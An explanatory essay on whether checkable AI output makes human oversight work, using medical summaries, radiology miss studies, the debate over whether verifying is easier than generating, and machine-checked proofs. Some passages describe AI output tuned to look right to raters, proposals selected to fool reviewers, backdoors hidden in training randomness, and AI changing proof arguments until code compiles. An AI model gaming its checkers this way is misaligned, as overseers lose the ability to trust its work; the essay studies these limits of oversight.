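# Does checkable output make human oversight of AI assistants effective?

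## What it means to check an AI assistant's output

Human oversight of an AI assistant usually means that a person, the checker, reads the assistant's output before anyone relies on it. In some set-ups, the checker is a second AI model. Output is checkable if a person could establish whether it is correct, given enough time, skill and access to the sources. People who recommend AI assistants for serious work often cite checkability, arguing that a human can find the assistant's mistakes.

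A doctor who inherits a patient with a 400-page file might ask an assistant for a summary and get back a single page listing 22 conditions, each with the number of the page in the file that supports it. Clinicians who tried a similar tool, described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, liked having references for verification, though one remarked that the clinician "still has to dig into the EMR" (the electronic medical record) for the details.

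The doctor's summary can be checked because it cites pages in a file the doctor can open, even if nobody ever opens it. Whether the doctor does check depends on the doctor's working day. Checking may also miss faults, since a doctor can open every reference and still approve a summary that differs slightly from the page it cites. It is easy to overlook both problems and assume that faults in checkable output will be caught. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) similarly argue in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that governance frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like when people do it.

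### Faults in the summary and misses by the checker

Suppose the hospital keeps a list of 100 conditions that matter for treatment. The patient's file documents 20 of them. The assistant's 22 claims, with numbers invented for the example, divide like this:

| | The file documents the condition | The file does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The summary lists it | 18 correct claims | 4 false positives |
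| The summary leaves it out | 2 false negatives | 76 correct silences |

A false positive is something the AI reports that is not there or not true. For example, the summary might list diabetes and cite page 212, where the word "diabetes" appears under the heading for family history. A false negative is something the AI leaves out that is there and belongs in the report, such as a bleeding disorder on page 91. Sensitivity is the share of real conditions that the summary reports, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of absent conditions that it correctly leaves out, here 76 of 80, or 95%. Computing specificity requires a fixed list of conditions, like the one used here, because ordinary prose has no natural count of the things it correctly did not mention.

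A miss is the checker's failure rather than the assistant's. It happens when the doctor accepts the summary with either kind of fault still in it. If the doctor then acts on the machine's wrong advice and treats the patient for diabetes, that is a commission error. If the doctor sends the patient to surgery without precautions because the summary did not mention bleeding, that is an omission error.

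Limited evidence suggests that AI summaries leave out information more often than they state something false. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected free-text comments from ten physicians on 147 AI-written summaries of patient notes. The comments included 46 about missing information and only 5 about false statements. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the summarised notes. Another confused moderate with severe narrowing of a heart valve. The tool ran on a GPT-4 version from March 2023 with a very small input limit, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to current assistants. The counts also include only what physicians noticed and chose to write down, and some of the 46 may reflect one doctor's taste in summaries.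 But Kahl and colleagues point out that "missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations". If so, the physicians probably overlooked more omissions than false statements.

### Looking, recognising, acting

A fault gets caught only if the checker looks in the right place, recognises the fault once it is in view, and then acts on it. As a formula:

P(catch) = P(look) × P(recognise, having looked) × P(act, having recognised)

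For the diabetes claim, the doctor has to open page 212, notice the family-history heading, and strike the claim out. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying them does not assume the steps are independent.

A checker who manages each step 90% of the time catches only about 73% of the faults (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). To catch 95%, the checker would need a little over 98% at every step. The overall catch rate also can't exceed the rate at the weakest step. If the doctor opens a random half of the page references and does the other steps at 90%, the catch rate for false positives falls to about 40%, and more medical expertise can't raise it above 50%. Page references help with looking, at least for claims in the summary, but they don't direct anyone to page 91, which is part of why omissions take more work to check for than claims.

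References can also make errors harder to recognize than one might expect. In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test set of AI answers with page citations, planting faults in roughly the proportions they had found in real model output. Of the 610 faulty citations, 362 pointed to the wrong page for a claim that the document supported elsewhere, which inconveniences the checker but doesn't make the answer untrue. In 113 cases the page supported only part of the claim, in 82 the document didn't support it anywhere, and in 53 the page gave a different value from the one in the answer. A hurried reader would plausibly accept partial support or an altered number, which are harder to notice than a complete mismatch.

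The chain closely resembles an earlier one from radiology. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe how Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. The recordings showed at which stage a clinician missed a nodule. In a search error, the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule. In a recognition error, they landed on it briefly (less than about half a second, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*) and moved on. In a decision error, the clinician looked at it for a long time, or came back to it, but did not report it. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

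Those percentages are shares of the misses, not failure rates for each step, which also depend on the overall miss rate. If a reader missed 27% of nodules with this split, the success rates would be roughly 92% for looking, 93% for recognising and 86% for deciding. The exact split probably doesn't deserve much weight, since *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports the traditional view that the three errors are about equally common across bone, breast and lung images.

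The match with the doctor's summary is also loose at the last step. A radiologist who stares at a spot and wrongly judges it harmless has made a decision error, but in the chain above that would count as a failure to recognise. "Acting" there means doing something about a fault one has already identified, and this can fail for reasons that have little to do with perception. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, the overseer may lack the authority, skill or willingness to intervene, or intervening may take too much time or money. The framework also mentions productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A doctor with ten more patients waiting may well see that page 212 is about a relative and still leave the claim in the record for the next doctor.

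### Where institutions rely on human review

Many rules assume that this chain holds. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, under which organisations should define and document human oversight, and the common deployment rule that a qualified person checks an output before it takes effect. The most explicit rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation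 bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search or judgement.

As of December 2026, Article 14 is law but does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, exams and credit, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the postponement is that technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline shows that the standards missed two deadlines and that one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

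Article 14 of the EU AI Act does a fair amount to make systems checkable and presupposes that someone has the job of overseeing them, but it doesn't specify how many faults that person has to catch. The closest it comes to such a standard is for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, migration and asylum uses. If two checkers each caught 73% of false matches and their misses were independent, about 7% would get past both. If the same faces fooled both checkers, more would get through, possibly as many as 27%.

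Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided, usually with help from other AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard descriptions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote about using limited human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Several scalable oversight methods still end with a person checking something. For instance, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling split a hard evaluation into simpler pieces that humans can supervise (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026). Any errors people miss in the simpler pieces carry over into the overall evaluation.

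### Why radiology is a useful test, and where it isn't one

To measure how many faults a checker misses, someone has to know where the faults were. In most office work nobody ever finds out. In radiology the truth often emerges later, when a tumour grows or a biopsy is done, and colleagues can check whether it was visible in the old image. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60–80% of radiologists' errors to abnormalities that the reader missed but that were visible in retrospect. Some of these may have been harder to see than "visible" suggests, because a tumour is easier to find once you know where it is. With text, even researchers who set out to identify the faults have trouble. Qian and colleagues started with 2,468 citations that an automatic procedure had labelled as wrong, and human annotators found that the cited page supported the claim in 450 of them.

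The checkers in radiology are also specialists, so poor results are harder to blame on a lack of expertise. With computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on a medical image, radiologists generally make their own interpretation first and then review the marks, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. There is also a long record to draw on, since the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first CAD system for screening mammography in 1998. *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues, 2008) described many years of intense research and a continuing dispute about whether CAD worked in practice. Its use with digital screening mammograms in the United States rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Radiologists have also studied problems that could well arise in checking text, including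 satisfaction of search, where readers detect fewer abnormalities when another one is present or already found.

The comparison has limits, though. A radiologist looking at a CAD mark knows it means there may be a cancer there. Naito observes that the reader of AI-written text first has to work out whether a passage is a factual report, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, because each calls for a different standard. He adds that people tend to judge easily processed text as true, and that generative models write fluently whether or not they are accurate. A patent office also can't control its caseload the way a hospital can. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before, in a surge that the trade press linked to AI drafting.

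CAD was also never trained to win its reader's approval. *Expanding Horizons* recounts that the developers of that first approved system trained it on several hundred cases of known breast cancer and normal mammograms. Developers train many chat assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which should remove the faults that raters notice but do much less about the faults they overlook. This training may even favour answers that look right over answers that are right. If so, the errors left in an assistant's output would be harder for a human to spot than those of an equally accurate CAD system, and evidence from radiology would overstate how well checking works for assistants.

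In one respect, though, the summary is easier to check than a CAD mark. The doctor can turn to page 212 and read the heading, while the radiologist has only the image until the biopsy, and looking harder at it cannot settle whether the mark is right. So a finding that radiologists misjudge marks they have examined carefully may not transfer to claims with a page reference, where the evidence is often decisive once someone reads it. A finding that they stop searching, or search less where CAD has marked nothing, is more worrying, because a page reference only helps a doctor who opens the file.

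## Why checking should be easier than producing, and where that fails

The belief that human review will work often starts from puzzles whose solutions are far easier to check than to find. Suppose a drawing has 50 points with lines between some of them, and the puzzle is to colour the points using three colours, if possible, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. There are about 7 × 10²³ ways to colour the points. Clever methods avoid trying most of them, but no known method is fast on every drawing. Anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each line once, which means 120 checks for a drawing with 120 lines.

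Colouring belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

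### Leike's case for handing research to AI

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, applied the idea to AI supervision in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He proposed that AI systems do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, while humans evaluate the results. This saves labour only if evaluation is easier than generation, so Leike gave examples from outside mathematics. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

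His most quantitative case is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees that judged the same papers in an experiment agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. But if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time even if they chose at random. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees caught a paper's faults, since both can overlook the same error.

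In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large body of code. But if a second AI model identifies a line and an input on which it goes wrong, a programmer can confirm the bug much more easily than find it. Several scalable oversight proposals, including critic models and debate between models, depend on this difference.

Leike listed exceptions himself. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted dog. He also worried that when code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. And a reviewer can't look for a trick they have never heard of. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used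 in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this would approve the training code. Leike still claimed that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Joe Carlsmith, in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, claims more cautiously that some parts of it seem easier to evaluate than others.

### A program that halts and a pile of sand

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition comes from a biased sample. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so it can only show that verification is easier than generation among those problems. His counterexample is the task of producing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write such a program, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly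 determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, who works on scalable oversight, replied in the comments with an analogy about piles of sand. If he is asked for a pile more than six inches tall, he can make one twelve inches tall, which nobody needs to measure carefully. If someone brings him a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, he would need very precise instruments and a precise definition of "tall" to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a client who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does. Another commenter said the producer should supply a proof along with the program, and the client can refuse the work if the proof is too hard to follow.

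Wentworth's example refutes the general slogan, but it has little bearing on ordinary delegation, because the easy task and the impossible one involve different programs. The writer can choose a program that prints "hello" and stops, which is also trivial to verify. The impossible task is to verify every program that anyone might submit.

Christiano's reply works when the checker can see that a case is doubtful. A doctor can send back a summary whose page references are missing or too vague to follow. But a summary that leaves out a patient's bleeding disorder looks as clear as one for a patient who doesn't have one, so a doctor who hasn't read the relevant page has no reason to send it back.

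Wentworth answered that verification becomes hard when an adversary searches for work that will fool the checker, or when the claim covers all possible cases. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that if missing a problem carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating to AI only needs a "meaningful probability of being caught". He added that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole but quite easy to verify a correct report of one. In results from a contest where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, he found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

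A meaningful chance of getting caught may well be enough to deter cheating or penalise bad work during training, but it does much less for the patient whose summary contains an undetected fault. A third commenter raised what seems to me the harder problem for Christiano's position. Suppose an AI reports problems one at a time, and people confirm and fix each one until it has nothing more to report. Having confirmed those reports doesn't give people a reason to believe that no problems remain.

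### Why accepting bad work is the worse mistake

A related dispute arose in the discussion of another of Leike's posts, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Leike commented that, when people judge AI-written research proposals, "precision matters much more than recall". Precision is the share of accepted proposals that are good, and recall is the share of good proposals that the reviewer accepts. Low recall only wastes computing time, because the AI can write more proposals.

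Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound. A generous reviewer accepts 9 of the sound ones and 1% of the other 990, or about 10 bad ones, so more than half of the accepted proposals are bad. A strict reviewer accepts only 1 sound proposal and nothing else. If the AI writes ten times as many proposals, the strict reviewer accepts 10 sound ones and no bad ones, while the generous reviewer accepts 90 sound ones and 99 bad ones, the same ratio as before.

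Wentworth objected that the 1% won't stay at 1%, because if developers select or train the AI for proposals that look promising to reviewers, they also select for proposals that fool them. Christiano thought the size of this problem depends on the field. Recognising good work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, but the gap is smaller in fields that rest on complicated judgements, and he placed alignment research somewhere in between. Leike himself doubted that unaided humans could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, and put his hope in humans with AI assistance.

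Another commenter used cryptography to show that learning to recognise good proposals can take a lot of work. The commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as discovering the kinds of attack a good cipher must resist, and pointed out that nobody has yet proved AES secure. Christiano still thought recognising a good cipher was easier than inventing one. Both can be right, since the commenter was counting the effort of building the expertise, while Christiano was counting the effort of using it.

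The advice to be strict applies quite well to AI assistants, since a second summary costs the hospital almost nothing. But strictness helps only if the reviewer can tell which summaries to reject, which is harder for some faults than for others.

### One page against the whole file

Consider a claim about the doctor's summary that a colleague might make:

*There is a page in the file that documents an important condition missing from the summary.*

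If this is true, the colleague can prove it by giving the page number. The doctor opens that page, sees the condition, looks for it in the summary and doesn't find it. The rest of the file doesn't matter. Now take the opposite claim:

*For every page in the file, the summary includes every important condition documented there.*

The doctor cannot prove from any single page that nothing was omitted, because finding no omission there leaves the other pages unchecked.

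The same difference separates NP from coNP, the class of problems where every "no" has a short certificate. "Can this drawing be coloured with three colours?" is in NP, because a colouring proves the "yes". "Is it impossible to colour this drawing with three colours?" is in coNP, because a colouring proves the "no". Nobody knows how to give a short certificate of impossibility for every drawing that can't be coloured, and most computer scientists believe there is no way to do it. One commenter on Wentworth's post called the question of whether a plan has no hidden message "more co-NPish than NP-ish", since seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to verify that there is no message.

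The comparison with complexity theory is only a rough guide. The theory describes how the work grows in the worst case as problems get larger, and by that standard both claims about the summary are easy, because the time needed to read a file grows only in proportion to its length. But the doctor cares about how many pages there are and how long each one takes to read.

If a doctor needs 2 minutes per page, checking the references in a summary with 12 claims, each citing a different page, takes 12 × 2 = 24 minutes. Checking for omissions means reading the whole file, which at 200 pages takes 200 × 2 = 400 minutes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the file grows to 400 pages and the summary stays the same length, checking the references still takes 24 minutes, but checking for omissions takes more than 13 hours.

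Without an assistant, the doctor would have spent roughly the same 400 minutes reading the file to write the summary. So checking for omissions takes almost as long as producing the summary. Searching only part of the file doesn't help much. Suppose the summary leaves out one condition, documented on a single page that none of the references cite. A doctor who spends another 24 minutes reading 12 of the remaining 188 pages, picked at random, has about a 6% chance of finding that page.

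A doctor can do better than picking at random. Searching a digital file for "bleeding" or the names of blood thinners takes a minute or two and covers every page, but only for a condition the doctor already has in mind. The search may also miss that condition if it appears in a scanned letter or under an unusual name. If the file contains a well-kept list of diagnoses, the doctor can compare the summary with that, but the check is only as complete as the list.

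False positives can raise the same problem when a reference fails. If the summary lists diabetes and the cited page doesn't mention it, the reference is wrong, but the claim may still be true, as it was for most of the faulty citations in Qian and colleagues' test set. One page is enough to show that the file supports the diagnosis, but if no page does, the doctor could have to read all 200 to establish that.

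### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

Many AI systems give explanations meant to help people catch more of their mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that in decision-making, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer may be useful to its developers, but it doesn't show a user whether that answer is right.

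Fok and Weld use a maze as an example. The AI says whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit. With no explanation, the user must solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore it. If the AI draws the route, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A line that crosses a wall doesn't prove the AI's answer wrong, though, because another route may exist. How much a drawn route helps also depends on the question. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI says which one is nearest. They conjecture that drawing the route to that exit wouldn't help much, but that drawing the shortest route to each of the three would.

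Two of the paper's text examples show that a highlighted quotation can settle some claims but not others. In one, the AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so. In the other, the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The quotation is accurate, but it can't support a claim about the review as a whole. Similarly, a page reference in a medical summary can settle a claim that a patient has diabetes, but it generally can't settle a claim such as "no significant heart disease", which depends on the whole record.

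Fok and Weld also sorted the results of earlier experiments by whether they showed complementary performance, meaning that people with AI advice and an explanation did better than either people or the AI alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Comparisons | Better than either alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 24 | 0 clearly; 3 did, but the explanation may have added nothing |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

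The split is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already public, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement. For instance, two experiments with multiple-choice questions about long texts were put in different categories. There are also only five successes. I would treat the table as support for a plausible theory and wait for experiments that classify the explanations in advance.

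A poor assistant can still be useful if users can verify its answers. In another of their examples, an AI classifies only 10% of images correctly, but users can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept the AI's correct answers and classify the remaining images themselves, reaching 82% accuracy (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80). That calculation leaves out the time spent checking the AI's answers, 90% of which are wrong.

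### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays only if the chance of a fault, multiplied by what the fault would cost, exceeds the cost of the check. Since a checker doesn't catch everything, the benefit also shrinks with the catch rate:

chance of a fault × catch rate × cost of the fault > cost of the check

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a doctor's time costs $3 a minute, a fault that reaches the patient costs $6,000 on average, and a check catches three faults in four. Checking the references costs $72, so it pays if more than 1.6% of summaries contain a false claim (72 ÷ (0.75 × 6,000)). Reading the whole 200-page file for omissions costs $1,200, so it pays only if more than about 27% of summaries leave out something equally serious.

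As the AI improves, the chance of a fault falls but checking takes as long as before, so at some point checking stops being worthwhile. A better AI can therefore lead to more faults reaching patients. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a false claim. The doctor checks them all and catches three-quarters of the faults, so 0.5% of summaries reach patients with a fault. A better model then lowers the fault rate to 1.5%, and the doctor stops checking because it is no longer worth the time. Three times as many faulty summaries now reach patients, even though the AI's fault rate has fallen by a quarter. Patients are better off than before only once that rate drops below 0.5%.

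The doctor was right to stop checking in terms of expected cost, which fell from $102 per summary (a $72 check plus $30 of remaining faults) to $90. But the hospital keeps the saved time, while patients suffer most of the additional faults. Whoever decides whether to check may also count only part of the harm. If only a tenth of the $6,000 falls on the hospital, its break-even point for checking references rises from 1.6% to 16%, and it will skip many checks whose total benefit to everyone exceeds their cost.

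Skipping the check is still reasonable in many cases, such as when someone will rewrite the draft anyway, or when a mistake will be noticed early and is easy to undo. It can also be reasonable when the person is much less reliable than the AI. Fok and Weld imagine a task on which people are right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. Over 100,000 cases, the AI makes about one mistake, while a person who always substituted their own answer would make about 40,000. Accepting the AI's answer is sensible there, even in the one case where it is wrong. However, someone who is bad at solving a task can still be good at checking an answer if it comes with evidence that easily settles whether it is right.

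All of this assumes that someone knows the AI's fault rate, and people who have stopped checking don't find out when it changes. One remedy is to keep checking a random sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1.6% of summaries contain a false claim, a hospital would need to check about 190 random summaries and find no false claims. At 24 minutes each, that would take 76 hours of a doctor's time, and more if the doctors overlook some of the faults. People might also get worse at noticing faults as faults become rarer, which would lower the catch rate.

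### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs are the best case for checkable output. A proof is correct only if every step is, so a checker has to verify them all, and people can miss an error for years. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every step.

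On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code but no paper, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). At one second per line, a person would need about 4,700 hours to read the 17 million lines. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

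The certification rests on four checks. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, working from an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. People concentrated on a statement short enough to read closely, while programs checked the 17 million lines of code.

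If people rely on programs to check output, someone has to check those programs. Lean's creator reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, including one with a formal proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote that kernel and its proof under heavy human supervision. A translation of the kernel into another programming language guards against compiler bugs, since the two compilers are unlikely to share the same bug. Some circularity remains because Lean's official kernel checks the new kernel's proof, but a false theorem would now have to get past several quite different programs.

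The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought this was more likely than a bug in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mathstodon. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper, a substantial but different result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code that compiled could easily have concluded that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

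In December 2026, Anthropic released a Lean proof, credited to a Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces, infinite-dimensional spaces with both lengths and angles. Mathematicians had long known the corresponding result for some Banach spaces, a broader class that needs only lengths. If the Lean theorem had been about Banach spaces, every kernel would still have accepted the proof, but mathematicians would have learned nothing new. To rule this out, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced the definitions in the theorem's statement back to Mathlib and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces.

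A correct formal theorem also doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. When an AI translates an argument into Lean, it can change the argument until the code compiles. The formal theorem still holds, but readers who want to rely on the written argument have to check it themselves.

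Formal proofs used to take too much work to be a reasonable demand. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 40 hours of work per textbook page and assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. Formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand would then take 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI needed 17. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison is between people's working hours and a company's computing time, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, the work would take 13,280 hours by hand. At OpenAI's speed, a mathematician can do what the commenter on Wentworth's post suggested and refuse any result that comes without a machine-checkable proof.

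The doctor can't yet ask for the same thing. A program could confirm that each cited page contains certain words, but to certify that nothing important is missing, it would need a precise statement of what counts as important for this patient. Someone would have to write and check that statement, and writing it for a 200-page medical file is much harder than stating the Riemann Hypothesis.

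## Radiology experiments on missing the second abnormality

Without a formal specification, the doctor has to search the file by eye, and will find some of the summary's faults before others. Suppose the doctor opens page 212, sees that the diabetes belongs to a relative, and strikes out the claim. The doctor might then be more suspicious, and so more likely to notice that the summary omits the bleeding disorder on page 91, or might feel that the checking is done. Radiologists have studied a similar situation since the 1960s, and in most of their experiments, one abnormality in an image makes readers less likely to report another.

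*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a dense mass there, which turned out to be cancer. A CT scan then showed a mass in her left breast, which was also cancer, and radiologists rechecking the mammogram found a sign of it that they had overlooked. One case can't show that the first tumour caused the miss, because they might have overlooked the sign anyway.

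Tuddenham in 1962 and Smith in 1967 suggested that a radiologist who has found an abnormality feels satisfied about what the image means and stops looking. Radiologists therefore call missing further abnormalities after finding one "satisfaction of search". *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, reports that nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years. Psychologists now often say "subsequent search misses", which doesn't presuppose a cause. The review cites an estimate that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology.

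### The same X-ray with and without a nodule

Around 1990, Kevin Berbaum's group at the University of Iowa took chest X-rays that each showed a real abnormality and made a copy of each with a simulated lung nodule added elsewhere. Radiologists read both versions, and the group compared how well they detected the real abnormality with and without the nodule. The versions were otherwise identical, so a consistent difference in detection had to come from the nodule. Comparing X-rays from different patients would have been simpler, but the ones with two abnormalities might have been harder to read for other reasons, such as more clutter. The group used nodules because they were one of the few abnormalities that anyone could simulate realistically.

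About half the X-rays in these experiments had no real abnormality, and radiologists also read those with and without an added nodule so that researchers could measure false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose radiologists report the real abnormality in 60 of 100 X-rays that have one, and report something in 20 of 100 that don't. With the nodule added, they report only 50 of the real abnormalities. If false alarms stay at 20, the radiologists have become worse at telling abnormal from normal. If false alarms fall to about 14, they can tell the difference roughly as well as before, but want stronger evidence before they report anything. Researchers distinguish these two possibilities using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

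Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, repeated the experiment with 20 radiologists and 64 digital chest X-rays, two decades after the original studies on film. Adding a nodule no longer changed how accurately radiologists detected the other abnormalities, but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report them. When the group reanalysed the film studies, they found the same reluctance along with a loss of accuracy. They concluded that the effect had changed. They didn't know why, but they suspected changes in training and practice.

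An abnormality that a radiologist half-notices but doesn't report is still a miss for the patient. But the remedy depends on whether radiologists have stopped seeing second abnormalities or have become reluctant to report them. Telling them to look harder won't help much if they are already looking but now need stronger evidence before reporting a second finding.

Adamo and colleagues point out one gap in Berbaum's design. The design measures how a nodule's presence affects whether radiologists find another abnormality, regardless of which they found first or whether they found the nodule at all. The usual explanations, however, all say that finding one abnormality interferes with finding another. This difference matters little when the nodule is obvious, because radiologists nearly always find it, but it could matter when the nodule is subtle.

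Obviousness also determines the direction of the effect, with the more obvious finding hiding the subtler one. Berbaum's nodules were more conspicuous than the real abnormalities and hid them. *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search* (Samuel, 1995) reported the reverse for eight radiologists. In that study the real abnormalities were obvious and the nodules subtle. The real abnormalities made the nodules harder to detect, but the nodules did not affect detection of the real abnormalities.

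### Whether readers stop too soon

If radiologists stop searching early because finding a nodule satisfies them, they should spend less time on an X-ray with an extra nodule. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed radiologists and found no significant difference, even though the radiologists missed more of the real abnormalities when the extra nodule was present. This result persuaded many researchers that Tuddenham and Smith had been wrong. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, for instance, treats early stopping as refuted in Berbaum's experiments but accepts that it contributes to some misses elsewhere.

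However, the total time includes the time a reader spends examining and reporting the nodule. As Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues note in *Satisfaction of search* (2026), this makes early stopping harder to detect. A reader who spends ten seconds on the nodule and ten seconds less on everything else has the same total time as one who saw no nodule.

A study of chest CT scans could separate less searching from more reluctance to report abnormalities, because a CT scan is a stack of slices and a computer can record how long each stays on the screen. Caldwell, Ellingson and colleagues (2013), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, added simulated nodules to scans that 32 radiology residents and fellows read in two experiments. When a nodule was added, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices containing it and 12 seconds less on the rest, according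 to Hollingworth and colleagues. Total reading time didn't differ significantly. Readers also missed more of the real abnormalities but raised fewer false alarms, and the ROC area stayed the same. So on CT, less searching and more reluctance occurred together. These readers were mostly still in training, and experienced radiologists might divide their time differently.

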